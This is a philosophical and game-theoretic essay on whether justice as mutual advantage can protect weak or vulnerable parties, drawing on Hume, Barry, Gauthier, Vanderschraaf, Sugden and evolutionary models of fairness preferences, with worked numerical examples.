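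The Melians could then appeal only to the Athenians' self-interest. They warned that Athens might one day need mercy itself, that neutral cities would turn against it, and that Sparta would come to their aid. Game theorists rely on similar things to protect a weak party: future dealings, reputation and allies. The Athenians replied that they accepted the risk of losing their empire, that the mainland cities would be slow to react, and that Athens controlled the sea a Spartan force would have to cross. Reputation even gave them a reason to attack, because their subjects would see friendship with an independent Melos as a sign of weakness. The Melians refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children, and sent 500 settlers to replace them.

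Glaucon, a character in Plato's *Republic*, offers a theory of justice that would explain the Athenians' attitude. He doesn't believe it and wants Socrates to refute it. On this theory, people gain by wronging others but lose more by being wronged. Those who can't do one without suffering the other therefore agree not to wrong each other. Anyone strong enough to wrong others safely "would be mad" to join the agreement.

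Glaucon illustrates the theory with a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. If a just man had such a ring, Glaucon suggests, he would behave no better. Glaucon also sees that a just man usually has a good reputation, so we can't tell whether he cares about justice or about the rewards of seeming just. Glaucon therefore asks Socrates to imagine a just man whom everyone thinks unjust, and an unjust man whom everyone thinks just.

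In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume applies a similar idea to whole groups. He imagines creatures that live among us and can reason, but are too weak to resist us or make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that justice, strictly speaking, would not restrain us. They could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. *Hume on Resentment* identifies the missing condition as a rough equality in the ability to make others feel one's resentment. Hume imagines the creatures obeying our commands, so they could still be useful to us, but they couldn't refuse.

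Hume says that this is plainly how we stand towards animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over the peoples they colonised "tempted us to imagine" that we stood the same way towards them, and that Europeans then threw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice. In many nations, he says, men have also reduced women to something like slavery. He thinks men are strong enough to maintain this if they stay united, but that women can usually break up their alliance by charm and persuasion. Even here, he attributes the better treatment of women to their influence over men.

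### Mutual advantage and impartiality

The political philosopher Brian Barry called the two rival ideas justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. Under mutual advantage, rules are just if everyone is better off with them than with no agreement, and people follow them out of self-interest. Under impartiality, rules are just if nobody could reasonably reject them, and people follow them because they want to live by rules they can justify to one another.

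Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, explains that Barry took the test of reasonable rejection from T. M. Scanlon. The people who apply it know their own talents and position, unlike those in Rawls's original position. Barry assumes that they are moral equals, that inequalities must be justifiable to whoever gets least, and that nobody can justify a policy to those who do badly under it merely by pointing to others who do well. If a system benefits 95 per cent of people at the expense of the other 5 per cent, that minority can reasonably reject it. In a bargain between self-interested people, the minority would have to accept it if refusing would leave them even worse off.

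Barry thought mutual advantage failed partly because self-interested people would break the rules whenever they could avoid detection. As Cross reports, Gauthier replied that people do best in the long run if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Jonathan Wolff added that cheating threatens a society only if it becomes widespread, and whether it does is a question of fact. The theory of repeated games supports Gauthier and Wolff to some extent, because it shows that cooperation among self-interested people can last if they are likely enough to detect cheating.

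Barry's main objection was about power. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, explains that a party strong enough to dominate others has an alternative to cooperating with them. The rules then need only give the weak slightly more than they would get under domination. Such an arrangement could be stable, so Gauthier's reply about trust doesn't answer the objection.

Defenders of mutual advantage can add a fairer starting point, as Gauthier did with his Lockean proviso, but they then have to explain where it comes from. In *Justice & its motives*, Weithman (2021) raises a similar problem for Peter Vanderschraaf, who treats justice as a set of conventions that people follow out of self-interest. Weithman argues that one of Vanderschraaf's conditions is plausible only if people already accept principles that come before the conventions.

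Rawls is hard to classify. *Someone Else's Shoes*, in the London Review of Books, reports Barry's view that Rawls, like Hume, had two theories of justice, one of which starts from people's existing preferences and calculates their mutual advantage. The philosopher Allan Gibbard placed Rawls between mutual advantage and impartiality. On his reading, people pursue their own good but are committed to treating well those who treat them well, as a matter of principle and not just strategy.

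According to Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls also measures mutual advantage from a benchmark of equality rather than from what each party would get without an agreement. Suppose a landowner and a tenant would get 50 and 10 without an agreement, and 40 each under an equal arrangement. They could also choose an arrangement that gives them 60 and 45, or one that gives them 80 and 35. Either of these would leave both parties better off than no agreement, but only the first would leave both better off than equality, because the second gives the tenant less than 40. Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off as well off as possible, also selects 60 and 45.

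The benchmark protects a tenant who is weak but productive. Barry objected that Rawls's theory still rests on returning like for like, and so leaves out people who can't benefit others, such as some people born with severe disabilities. According to Lister, Allen Buchanan, G. A. Cohen and Martha Nussbaum made similar criticisms. In Rawls's defence, Samuel Freeman pointed out that Rawls thought we owe justice to anyone capable of a sense of justice, whether or not they can retaliate or benefit us.

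### Four tests

Suppose three landowners each give their tenants half the harvest. One is conditionally fair, one returns good treatment on principle, as Rawls would on Gibbard's reading, and one is impartial. As long as the tenants are healthy and free to leave, an observer can't tell the landowners apart by the shares they give.

The conditionally fair landowner compares what he can gain now with what he may lose later. Suppose he could keep an extra 20 this year by weighing the grain dishonestly, but would lose 40 in later years if someone found out and acted on it. Let k be the chance that the cheating comes to light, a the chance that the tenant or someone else can and will respond, and w the chance that the landowner is still farming there when they do. Honesty pays if

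40 × k × a × w > 20.

If each chance is 0.9, the expected loss is about 29, so the landlord deals honestly. He no longer has a reason to be fair if any of the three chances falls to zero, or if losing the tenant would cost him nothing. Each of these four changes provides a test. The table assumes that nobody else will act for the tenant.

| Test | Change in the tenant's situation | Conditionally fair landowner | Landowner who reciprocates on principle | Impartial landowner |
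|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other party loses power | The tenant can no longer leave or retaliate, but still works | Takes more than half | Keeps to half | Keeps to half |
| Nobody is watching | The landowner weighs the grain alone, and nobody can check | Under-reports the harvest | Reports it honestly | Reports it honestly |
| The dealings are about to end | The landowner will move away for good after this harvest | Underpays the tenant | Pays in full | Pays in full |
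| The other party contributes nothing | An injury leaves the tenant permanently unable to work | Evicts him | Depends on what reciprocity requires | Gives his needs as much weight as before |

A landowner can benefit from cheating well before the chance of being found out reaches zero. If that chance, k, falls from 0.9 to 0.6, his expected loss from cheating is about 19.4, and he gains by cheating even though someone will probably find out.

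If the tenant's half of the harvest is payment for labour, an impartial landowner may stop paying it when an injury leaves the tenant unable to work. But he can't treat the tenant's hunger as less important than it was before the injury. The test of impartiality is how much weight he gives the tenant's interests, and his decisions may change when the tenant's circumstances do.

Passing all four tests does not prove that someone is impartial. A landowner who cares deeply about his tenant might pass them all and still cheat a stranger. He might also be honest when alone out of habit, or because he can never be sure he is alone. Gauthier's trustworthy person keeps agreements even when cheating would go unnoticed, and so passes the second and third tests. But keeping agreements doesn't help someone too weak to get a fair one.

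Equal shares are also weak evidence of an impartial motive. Binmore describes foraging societies that share food through what anthropologists call tolerated stealing. Eve takes some of Adam's food because she thinks he has too much, and Adam can't resist if the rest of the group agrees with her. Even people who give food away sometimes say they do so only to avoid envy and the punishment that may follow.

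### Whether conditional fairness could become impartial

The argument that conditional fairness can't amount to impartiality has four premises:

1. A conditionally fair person treats another party fairly only while that party, or someone acting for it, can reward fairness or punish its absence.
2. Parties differ in their ability to do this and in how many allies they have, and they can lose both.
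3. The weight that a conditionally fair person gives to a party's interests therefore depends on its power or usefulness.
4. Impartiality requires a weight that depends on neither.

Conditional fairness and impartiality therefore differ even when they lead to the same behaviour. The first and last premises are true by definition, so an opponent would have to attack the second. If courts were so thorough that everyone always had a protector, the conditionally fair landowner would treat even an injured tenant well. But judges also need a reason to protect someone who can do nothing for them. If they protect him only for what they get in return, the tenant is safe only while someone with power benefits from his protection. If they protect him because his interests matter to them, the arrangement depends on their concern for him and not on conditional fairness alone.

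The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to be impartial or that every kind of reciprocity depends on power.

Binmore denies that impartiality has any authority beyond the norms people follow. He says that neither he nor anyone else has moral authority for preferring one kind of society to another. His hopes for a better society are accidents of his upbringing, but he still has them, and people who share such hopes can change a society if enough of them are close to power.

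This reply refutes none of the four premises. It also gives conditional fairness no more authority than impartiality, since Binmore regards existing norms as products of history too. An impartial landowner's concern for his injured tenant may be an accident of his upbringing, but it still gives him a reason to help.

Barry claims less than Binmore's attack on moral philosophers might suggest. Cross reports that Barry assumes a desire to live in a society whose members all freely accept its rules. Barry also acknowledges that he is showing what follows for people who already accept that human beings are fundamentally equal, and he doesn't claim he can argue a purely selfish person into impartiality. He and Binmore therefore disagree largely about how far the desire for freely accepted rules can change what people do. Barry thinks most people accept the need to justify social rules to one another,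 but Binmore thinks people won't accept a reform as fair if its results seem unfair by their established customs, and that those customs reflect the existing balance of power.

### Reciprocity as part of justice

Lister argues that reciprocity is part of justice itself and not just a concession to human selfishness. In his view, people share fairly in order to relate to one another as equals, and such a relationship has to be mutual. If I share fairly with someone who would never do the same for me, I may reduce inequality between us, but we don't recognise each other as equals. My duty to share therefore depends on reasonable assurance that others will do their part if they can.

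The words "if they can" distinguish this view from conditional fairness. A tenant who could work but prefers to live off the landowner shows a lack of respect, but an injured tenant who can't work does not, so Lister would let the injured tenant keep his claim to a share of what society produces. On this interpretation, a landowner who reciprocates on principle passes the fourth test.

Lister also thinks that some duties don't depend on reciprocity. These include duties not to kill or torture people, to rescue someone from drowning if it requires little sacrifice, even if that person wouldn't do the same for us, to repair the damage we do, and, within limits, to help create just institutions. He explains that in cases such as killing and rescue, a life or great suffering is at stake, whatever the relationship between the parties. But a fair share is comparative, and two people can have unequal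 shares while both live well.

Cohen held that inequalities due to luck are unjust in themselves. On this view, sharing fairly does some good even when the other party wouldn't reciprocate, so there is less reason to wait for assurance that they will. Lister replies that such inequalities become a matter of justice only when we create them or let them determine how we share the benefits of cooperation.

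Lister's view would protect the creatures in Hume's example despite their weakness, as long as their reason includes a sense of justice. But he accepts that we cannot owe justice to beings wholly incapable of mutual recognition, unless they once had that capacity or will develop it. We would still owe them humane treatment, as Hume said of his creatures. Lister does not regard this exclusion as a flaw, because he thinks extending justice to everyone would weaken its demands.

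Lister says that rich countries should ask whether poor ones would share fairly if their positions were reversed, and that they can't excuse themselves by pointing to other rich countries that don't share. This test is hard to apply in practice because weak parties have had little chance to show how they would behave if they were strong, and rich countries have an interest in concluding that poor ones would not share. Lister's condition is much closer to impartiality than conditional fairness is, but the stronger party may in practice get to decide whether the weaker one has met it.

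### Whether moral concern widens by itself

Conditional fairness might still lead to impartiality over time, if norms that begin in small groups gradually extend to everyone. Hume describes such a process, in which rules of justice first hold within a family, then among families that form a society, and then among societies that deal with one another. He says the boundaries of justice grow with "the force of their mutual connexions". That explains why justice would come to include new trading partners, but it gives no reason to include people who have nothing to trade.

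The philosopher Peter Singer calls this process the expanding circle. Binmore thinks it occurs when people mistakenly apply the rules of a smaller circle to a larger one, for instance by behaving in a single encounter as though there will be many more. The habit lasts only if it happens to be stable in the larger circle too. He thinks the same kind of mistake first led people to treat strangers as kin.

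A simple example shows where this process would stop. Suppose Adam loses 1 unit of welfare when he helps someone, and the person he helps gains 3. If natural selection has led him to value a sibling's welfare half as much as his own, he counts a sibling's gain as 1.5, so he helps. If he mistakenly treats a stranger the same way, he loses 1 and gains 3 only if the stranger later does as much for him. On average, he benefits if the chance of that is above one-third. With someone who can never help him, the chance is zero, and he loses 1 each time.

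The rule may still cover some people who can't reciprocate if they are hard to identify. Suppose one stranger in ten can never return help and the others each return it half the time. Adam gains an average of 0.9 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.35 per encounter if he helps everyone, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 if he helps only those who might return it. Helping everyone is the better rule only if telling the two groups apart would reduce his gain by more than 0.1 per encounter.

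The historical evidence that concern keeps widening is mixed. Europeans had more and more contact with colonised peoples, yet by Hume's own account they abandoned the restraints of justice in dealing with them. But many countries now forbid cruelty to animals, which can't reward people for obeying these laws or punish them for breaking them. Hume could explain these laws by humanity rather than justice, but mutual advantage alone doesn't explain why people would want them.

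## Can rules of mutual advantage protect those who have nothing to offer?

Some people will never be able to return a favour, however long others deal with them. Vanderschraaf, who bases justice on convention and self-interest, calls people vulnerable if they are "unable through their own efforts to contribute to the cooperative surplus". This surplus is what people gain by working together and restraining themselves. Sugden (2019) writes in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection* that this category includes young children, old people with dementia and people severely disabled from birth.

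Eriksson (2022) points out in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that few people can do nothing for others. She counts as vulnerable those who add less to the surplus than they need to take from it. A person can also contribute through restraint. Two musicians who can't practise at the same time each contribute by keeping quiet while the other plays. Someone too weak to disturb anyone has no restraint to offer, so others gain nothing by restraining themselves in return.

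The Vulnerability Objection challenges theories of justice as mutual advantage. If only those who add to the gains receive a share, vulnerable people have no claim of justice to anything. Critics such as Nussbaum think a theory with this result can't be right about justice.

Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people severely disabled from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Even useful animals are excluded. A cow gives milk, but the farmer can take it without her agreement, so he gains nothing by bargaining with her.

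In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) rejects the Contribution Requirement, his name for the assumption that only contributors receive a share. In his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), he says that people who follow the rules can expect others to treat them according to the rules, and that people who break the rules can expect to lose that treatment. These conditions don't cover someone who can neither follow nor break the rules, so a theorist has to decide whether to add the Contribution Requirement, and Vanderschraaf leaves it out.

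### Sugden's mutual aid game

Vanderschraaf's defence builds on a game Sugden devised to model a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too sick or injured to work, the others took up a collection for him. In each period of the game, one worker falls sick at random, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. Everyone starts in good standing. A worker who fails to help a sick colleague in good standing loses his own good standing, and regains it when he next makes a required contribution. Nobody has to help a sick worker who is in bad standing.

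Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker. A worker who withholds a contribution saves 1. But if he falls sick in the next period, he goes without nine contributions, worth 27, and he stays in bad standing until he is well enough to contribute. Let w again be the probability of another period, and let L be the average cost of starting a period in bad standing. Since he has a one-in-ten chance of falling sick,

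L = (27 + wL)/10, so L = 27/(10 − w).

Contributing is the better choice when wL is greater than 1, which means that w must be above 10/28, or about 0.36.

Suppose that two of the ten fall sick as often as the others but can never contribute, and that the rule always counts them as in good standing. A sick contributor then gets only seven contributions, worth 21, and w must be above 10/22, or about 0.45. With five workers who can't contribute, w must be above 0.77. With six, the other four lose as much as they gain on average, so no value of w is high enough. Self-interested workers can therefore keep up a custom of helping people who will never help them, as long as there aren't too many such people.

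### Providers and recipients

Vanderschraaf's own model, the Indefinitely Repeated Provider-Recipient Game, combines the ultimatum and dictator games. Eriksson explains how it works:

- In each round, chance decides who will be a provider, an active recipient or an inactive recipient, and pairs providers with recipients.
- The provider produces a good and offers the recipient a share.
- An active recipient can accept the offer or destroy the good. An inactive recipient can only take what the provider leaves.
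- A provider who offers less than half to an innocent recipient becomes guilty. Members who have always offered innocent recipients half are innocent.
- Providers give guilty recipients nothing. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

An inactive recipient can't punish a provider who keeps everything, but the other members can. They refuse to share with the guilty provider when he is a recipient, and they destroy his goods when he is a provider.

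To see when this works, imagine a community of 100, of whom ten are permanently inactive. In each round, 50 members provide and 50 receive. The recipients are the ten permanently inactive members, 15 who are temporarily inactive, and 25 who are active. The other 90 members, the contributors, move at random among the remaining roles. Suppose the benefit of a share is the square root of its size, so that a whole good is worth 1 and half a good about 0.71. Sharing then raises the total benefit, as it did for Binmore's foragers.

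The table shows the average benefit per round under four rules.

| Providers share equally with | Each contributor gets | Each permanently inactive member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.56 | 0 |
| Active recipients only | 0.67 | 0 |
| Everyone | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Everyone except the permanently inactive | 0.74 | 0 |

Contributors do better by sharing with everyone than by ignoring all inactive recipients, because they are often inactive themselves.

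Sharing with everyone is also an equilibrium if the community is likely enough to continue. A provider who keeps a whole good gets 1 now instead of 0.707. Once guilty, he benefits only when he provides for an inactive recipient, who can't reject his offer. That happens in 50/90 × 25/50 of later rounds, so he averages 0.278. By the formula for punishments in repeated games, sharing is the better choice if

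w > (1 − 0.707)/(1 − 0.278),

or about 0.41.

It is hard to explain why recipients would punish a guilty provider by rejecting his generous offers, since they give up a benefit and the rules would not make them guilty for accepting. But the arrangement can work without these rejections. If recipients accepted whatever guilty providers offered, a guilty provider would average 0.556 by keeping all his goods, and sharing would still be the better choice if w were above about 0.66. Providers have a reason to carry out the rest of the punishment, since they gain by giving guilty recipients nothing.

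The model also allows some people to contribute more than others. Vanderschraaf considers an unlucky member who meets only inactive recipients whenever she is a provider. Eriksson reports that she still does better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with active recipients if she is inactive more than 0.2929 of the time. Square-root benefits give the same figure. If she provides whenever she is active and is inactive in a fraction x of rounds, sharing only with active recipients gives her an average of 1 − x per round. Sharing with everyone gives her 0.7071 in every round, which is more than 1 − x when x is above 0.2929.

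Eriksson accepts that Vanderschraaf has shown why self-interested people might share equally despite contributing unequally. But she thinks the crucial case is someone who is inactive nearly all the time. That person gains from universal sharing, but the others gain more by excluding them. In the community of 100, a rule that excludes only the permanently inactive gives each contributor about 0.03 more per round and is stable whenever w is above about 0.39. Universal sharing and this rule are therefore both equilibria if w is, say, 0.6.

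Which of the two rules holds depends on what the contributors expect of one another. If they treat neglect of a permanently inactive member as an offence, each has a selfish reason to share with that member; otherwise, none does. The vulnerable have no part in enforcing either rule.

### Is it enough that protection is possible?

In *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Van Schoelandt (2022) distinguishes three objections that critics often conflate: that mutual advantage can't protect the vulnerable, that it doesn't guarantee their protection, and that it probably won't protect them.

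Vanderschraaf's game is a counterexample to the claim that rules of mutual advantage can't protect those who have nothing to offer. If members can agree to share with those who can't contribute, this reasoning doesn't limit the beneficiaries to human adults and children. Vanderschraaf argues that the rules might then cover embryos and some nonhuman creatures, and he concludes that the real danger for his theory is that it includes too much. The model does permit these wider rules, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to choose them.

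Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage does not guarantee protection for the vulnerable, and thinks its defenders have to argue that such a guarantee is too much to ask of a theory of justice. Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, replies that the objection was always about more than whether mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable. Those who raise it hold that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone, vulnerable or not, in every relevant situation. Vanderschraaf has shown only that mutual advantage can lead to such concern in some situations.

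Von Platz's reply defeats the claim that the game shows what we owe to vulnerable people. A community that excludes them is also following an equilibrium, so mutual advantage alone gives no reason to call it unjust. The reply has less force against a theory that only explains how rules of justice arise and last, since such a theory should allow for the many communities that have neglected the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf has described his project as mainly explanatory. But he also rejects the Contribution Requirement partly because its results conflict with our considered judgements about justice, which is a reason suited to a theory of what justice requires.

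Van Schoelandt sets aside the related question of whom the duty is owed to, but notes that some critics would object even if vulnerable people received every benefit, if the duty to provide those benefits were owed only to others. In the provider-recipient game, a provider shares with an inactive recipient because the other contributors will punish him if he doesn't. If they all agreed to excuse the provider, he would have no reason to share.

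### Would contributors choose to share?

Eriksson thinks that self-interested contributors would exclude anyone they could identify as permanently vulnerable. The surplus would be the same size, and they would divide it among fewer people. She considers several ways of showing that these people contribute after all:

- **Changing the surroundings.** Someone who can't walk may be able to work in a building with ramps. Rehabilitation can help others. But self-interested contributors will pay for either only if they expect to get back more than they spend.
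- **Different talents.** Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and contributed a great deal to physics. Some people, however, can't contribute much in any field.
- **Trust and affection.** Vulnerable people may make a society more trusting, or give love to those who look after them. Eriksson replies that other people can do this too, and that nobody's survival should depend on making a carer feel loved.
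- **Obeying the law.** Even someone who can't work can refrain from crime. But others won't pay much for the restraint of a person who could do little harm, and being left in peace doesn't feed anyone.

These arguments extend the rules to more people, which matters a good deal in practice, but they all still make a person's share depend on whether others benefit from including them.

Eriksson also accuses Vanderschraaf of a double standard. Vanderschraaf criticises Gauthier for assuming property rights before the bargain starts, when they should result from it. But Vanderschraaf himself asks people to contribute only if they can. Eriksson thinks this is also a moral assumption from outside the bargain, since contributors would do better without it.

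Eriksson's argument is strongest where the contributors can choose their rule together, as in a social contract, and weaker where a custom of sharing with everyone already exists. There, a single provider who stops sharing with the permanently inactive loses more through punishment than he saves, even though all the contributors would gain if they changed the rule together. She recognises that the game has several equilibria, but replies that self-interested people would have had no reason to set up punishments for neglecting the vulnerable.

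Sugden offers an account of how rules of mutual advantage might come to protect people who have nothing to offer. He agrees with Eriksson that contributors and vulnerable people don't benefit each other in these games. In his own game, with two vulnerable workers out of ten, each contributor gains 1.2 per period from the custom of mutual aid, but would gain 1.4 if contributors helped only one another. Sugden also notes that mutual aid probably began with agreements between pairs of people, like Hume's two farmers. Nobody would have made such an agreement with a person who couldn't help.

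But once the custom exists, people can easily stretch it. Members used to the rule that everyone who is well should contribute may start to understand it as including "if they can". They may also find it inhumane to refuse help to a fellow worker who, through no fault of his own, can't pay his way. After the rule has changed, self-interest supports it. People also come to resent those who break it, because they rely on one another's compliance, and bystanders share their resentment. On Sugden's account, this shared disapproval makes the rule a moral obligation.

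Sugden doesn't mind if the original motive was humanity rather than justice. Hume thought we would owe his imagined weak creatures only humane treatment, but Sugden argues that Hume did not regard duties of humanity as weaker or optional. Hume thought a father was obliged to care for his children and a rich man to share with the destitute. Every parish in eighteenth-century Britain had a legal duty to support its poor, funded by a local property tax. For Hume, duties of justice and humanity differ in the feelings that give rise to them. Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, also thinks that critics misread Hume, because in Hume's theory mutual advantage explains only how property and promise-keeping began.

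The philosopher Clark Wolf thinks the label does matter. If theorists use Hume's conditions to decide who is represented when people choose principles of justice, the claims of those who need lifelong care will get much lower priority. Wolf would treat such care as a fundamental requirement of justice.

Sugden's defence shows that Hume did not claim we owe the vulnerable nothing. It doesn't show that mutual advantage protects them, because on his account people extend the rule to the vulnerable out of humanity, and self-interest only maintains it.

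### What protection would require

The most obvious protectors are people who care about someone vulnerable and are strong enough to be worth dealing with. Parents, for example, can insist that others look after their disabled child. Eriksson objects that this leaves out people whom nobody loves, and that a child may lose this protection when the parents die.

People can also protect strangers. Suppose the custom in the community of 100 excludes the permanently inactive, and some contributors protest by giving nothing to providers who follow the custom and rejecting their offers. If w is 0.9, providers no longer gain by neglecting the inactive once about 13 per cent of contributors protest. The figure is low because a provider saves little by neglecting them and loses a lot when others shun him. But this holds only if the other contributors tolerate the protest. Under the existing custom,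 someone who gives nothing to an innocent recipient becomes guilty, so the protesters could lose their own standing.

Uncertainty about the future can give even selfish contributors a reason to protect the vulnerable. A contributor gains about 0.03 per round from excluding the permanently inactive, but loses 0.71 per round if he becomes one of them. He therefore does better under a rule that covers everyone if he expects to be permanently inactive for more than about 4 per cent of his future rounds. A rule covering only those who had once contributed would require less of him and protect him just as well, but it would leave out people disabled from birth.

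Cai explains in *Reciprocity and the Case of Disability in Contractarian Theories of Justice* that Barry saw the same limit in what he called reciprocity as mutual aid. People who help others now can expect help when they need it, but this gives them no reason to include "chronic bad risks", who will always need more than they can return. Rawls's original position could remove the limit, since people there don't know their own abilities, but Rawls assumed that everyone in it could cooperate fully and set severe permanent disability aside. Cai thinks Rawls did so because he expected people to support only rules that fit their habit of returning like for like. Cai thinks institutions can change that habit, and suggests that risk-sharing schemes could teach people a more generous kind of reciprocity.

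Selfish contributors may also protect vulnerable people because singling them out takes more effort than it is worth. Eriksson suggests that this could explain why humans evolved a general tendency to share with the weak. In the community of 100, ten of the 25 inactive recipients in each round are permanently inactive, and a provider saves 0.29 by refusing one of them. On average, checking an inactive recipient is therefore worth at most 0.12. If checking reduces their payoff by more than that, contributors do better to share with everyone.

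Mistaken refusals also reduce the benefit of exclusion to contributors. A provider who wrongly refuses a temporarily inactive contributor gains 0.29, but the recipient loses 0.71. With ten permanently inactive recipients and 15 temporarily inactive ones, exclusion would stop benefiting contributors as a group only if providers misjudged nearly half of the temporary cases. If only one inactive recipient in ten were permanently inactive, an error rate of 8 per cent would be enough. The risk of mistakes therefore most protects people whose conditions are rare and hard to recognise, but Eriksson thinks severe and permanent disability is usually easy to recognise.

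## Can fairness come to be valued for its own sake?

Selfish contributors gain by excluding people who will never be able to contribute, but people who valued fairness for its own sake, or terminally, might include them anyway. Valuing fairness instrumentally means valuing it as a means to something else. A landowner who values fairness instrumentally gives his tenant half the harvest because he wants to keep the tenant. If he values it terminally, he wants the tenant to have half even if he could safely give less.

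Valuing fairness for its own sake looks like a handicap. A selfish landowner can share when sharing benefits him and cheat when it doesn't, while a landowner who hates cheating gives up the second option. In 1992 the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced what is now known as the indirect evolutionary approach, a way to work out whether such a handicap could spread. In their models, selection acts on preferences instead of strategies. People choose what they prefer, given what they expect others to do, but a preference becomes more common only if the people who hold it get higher material payoffs, such as money, food or surviving children, regardless of how satisfying it is to act on.

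### When others can see what you mind

In the ultimatum game described earlier, proposers offer either 5 or 1 of ten dimes. Suppose that everyone plays both roles equally often. Some people mind unfair offers so much that accepting 1 dime feels like losing 2, so they would rather reject it and get nothing. The others accept either offer. As proposers, both kinds care only about how many dimes they get. The table shows what each kind earns as a responder.

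| Responder | Proposers can see her type | Proposers can't see it, and few responders mind |
|---|---|---|
| Minds unfair offers | 5 | 0 |
| Doesn't mind | 1 | 1 |

A proposer who can see that a responder dislikes low offers will offer her 5 dimes, because she would reject a low offer and leave him with nothing. She therefore earns 4 dimes more than a selfish responder without ever having to reject an offer, and the dislike spreads through the population. A selfish responder could threaten to reject 1 dime, but a proposer who knew her type would not believe her, since she would prefer the dime to nothing once he had offered it. So the dislike has to be real to be profitable, and the person who feels it isn't calculating what it will earn her. Güth (1995) similarly argued in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* that a desire to repay harm can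 succeed even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage.

If proposers cannot tell which responders mind low offers, and few people do, low offers take over and the responders who mind become rarer, as refusers did in the earlier model. Being recognised some of the time can be enough to prevent this decline. If a proposer recognises a responder who minds with probability v, and never mistakes a selfish responder for one, that responder earns 5v dimes on average, which is more than the selfish responder's 1 dime when v is above one-fifth.

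Pretence makes it harder for the preference to spread while it is rare. Suppose proposers recognise 80 per cent of the responders who mind low offers, but 20 per cent of selfish responders convincingly fake anger. If ten people in a hundred mind, 8 of them and 18 pretenders will look angry. A low offer to someone who looks angry then succeeds 18 times in 26 and earns 6.2 dimes on average, so proposers do better to ignore the anger. They have reason to take it seriously only once more than a sixth of the population really minds.

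### Commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger and guilt can benefit people by committing them to acts they would otherwise have reason to avoid. This works only if others can recognise the emotions, and Frank pointed to signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. With Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, he later had strangers talk for half an hour, then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and predict what each partner would do. Of the people expected to defect, more than half did, compared with about a quarter of all participants. Participants could promise to cooperate, so they may have been judging one another's promises as well as character.

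Gauthier gave commitment a central place in his theory of morality. A straightforward maximiser makes whichever choice benefits him most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly.

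In Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma, let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her. Their average payoffs are:

- constrained maximisers: 2 + rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximisers: 2 + 2rq

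Constrained maximisers do better than unconstrained ones when p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r, where p is the chance that they recognise one another, q is the chance that they mistake an impostor for one of their own, and r is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth is, p must be more than 11 times q. If people were opaque, so that no one could tell who was constrained, p and q would be equal and constrained maximisers would never do better.

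Derek Parfit objected that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that leads to irrational acts. That is a problem for Gauthier's claim that keeping bargains is rational, but it doesn't affect the explanation of how the disposition could spread. A constrained maximiser who has come to care about keeping agreements may keep them even when nobody would catch her cheating. But she does this only with people who would do the same, and only in agreements that benefit her.

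Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised these points in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). If people can observe one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which rules out universal defection in Skyrms's Prisoner's Dilemma. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so everyone defects. Hidden preferences for fairness can still survive where they don't lower people's material payoffs. In the demand game, if everyone else claims half the cake, someone who loves equality and someone who only wants the most cake will both claim half, so they earn the same.

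In *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game*, Kim and Lee (2023) model two players who bid in turn for shares of a pie of unknown size. They found that fair players, who dislike unequal shares, take over when everyone knows everyone else's type, but selfish players usually do when types are hidden. Two selfish players bid so aggressively that they reach agreement only a quarter of the time. A fair player won't give way to a high first bid, so a selfish opponent who knows this bids less. With the strongest dislike of unequal shares they considered, a fair player averages about 0.119 of the largest possible pie against a selfish one, while two selfish players average 0.094 each.

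Kim and Lee describe their result as fragile under even slight uncertainty, but their main calculation assumes that players know only how common each type is, which is a much bigger change than an occasional mistake. Dekel and colleagues found that efficiency remains necessary for stability when observation is almost perfect, at least if players don't randomise.

### Hidden motives that still pay

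People can't inspect one another's motives as one computer program might inspect another's code. But *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) shows that even a completely hidden dislike of unfair offers can spread in a small group. Suppose N people each play the ten-dime game with everyone else in both roles, and all of them offer 1 dime. A person who minds unfair offers loses 1 dime per encounter as a responder, because she rejects the offer. But she never has to make an offer to herself, so as a proposer she meets one fewer rejecter than a selfish person does, which gains her an average of 9/(N − 1) dimes per encounter. She therefore earns more than a selfish person whenever N is below 10. In a group of five, for example, she gains 2.25 dimes per encounter as a proposer and loses 1 as a responder.

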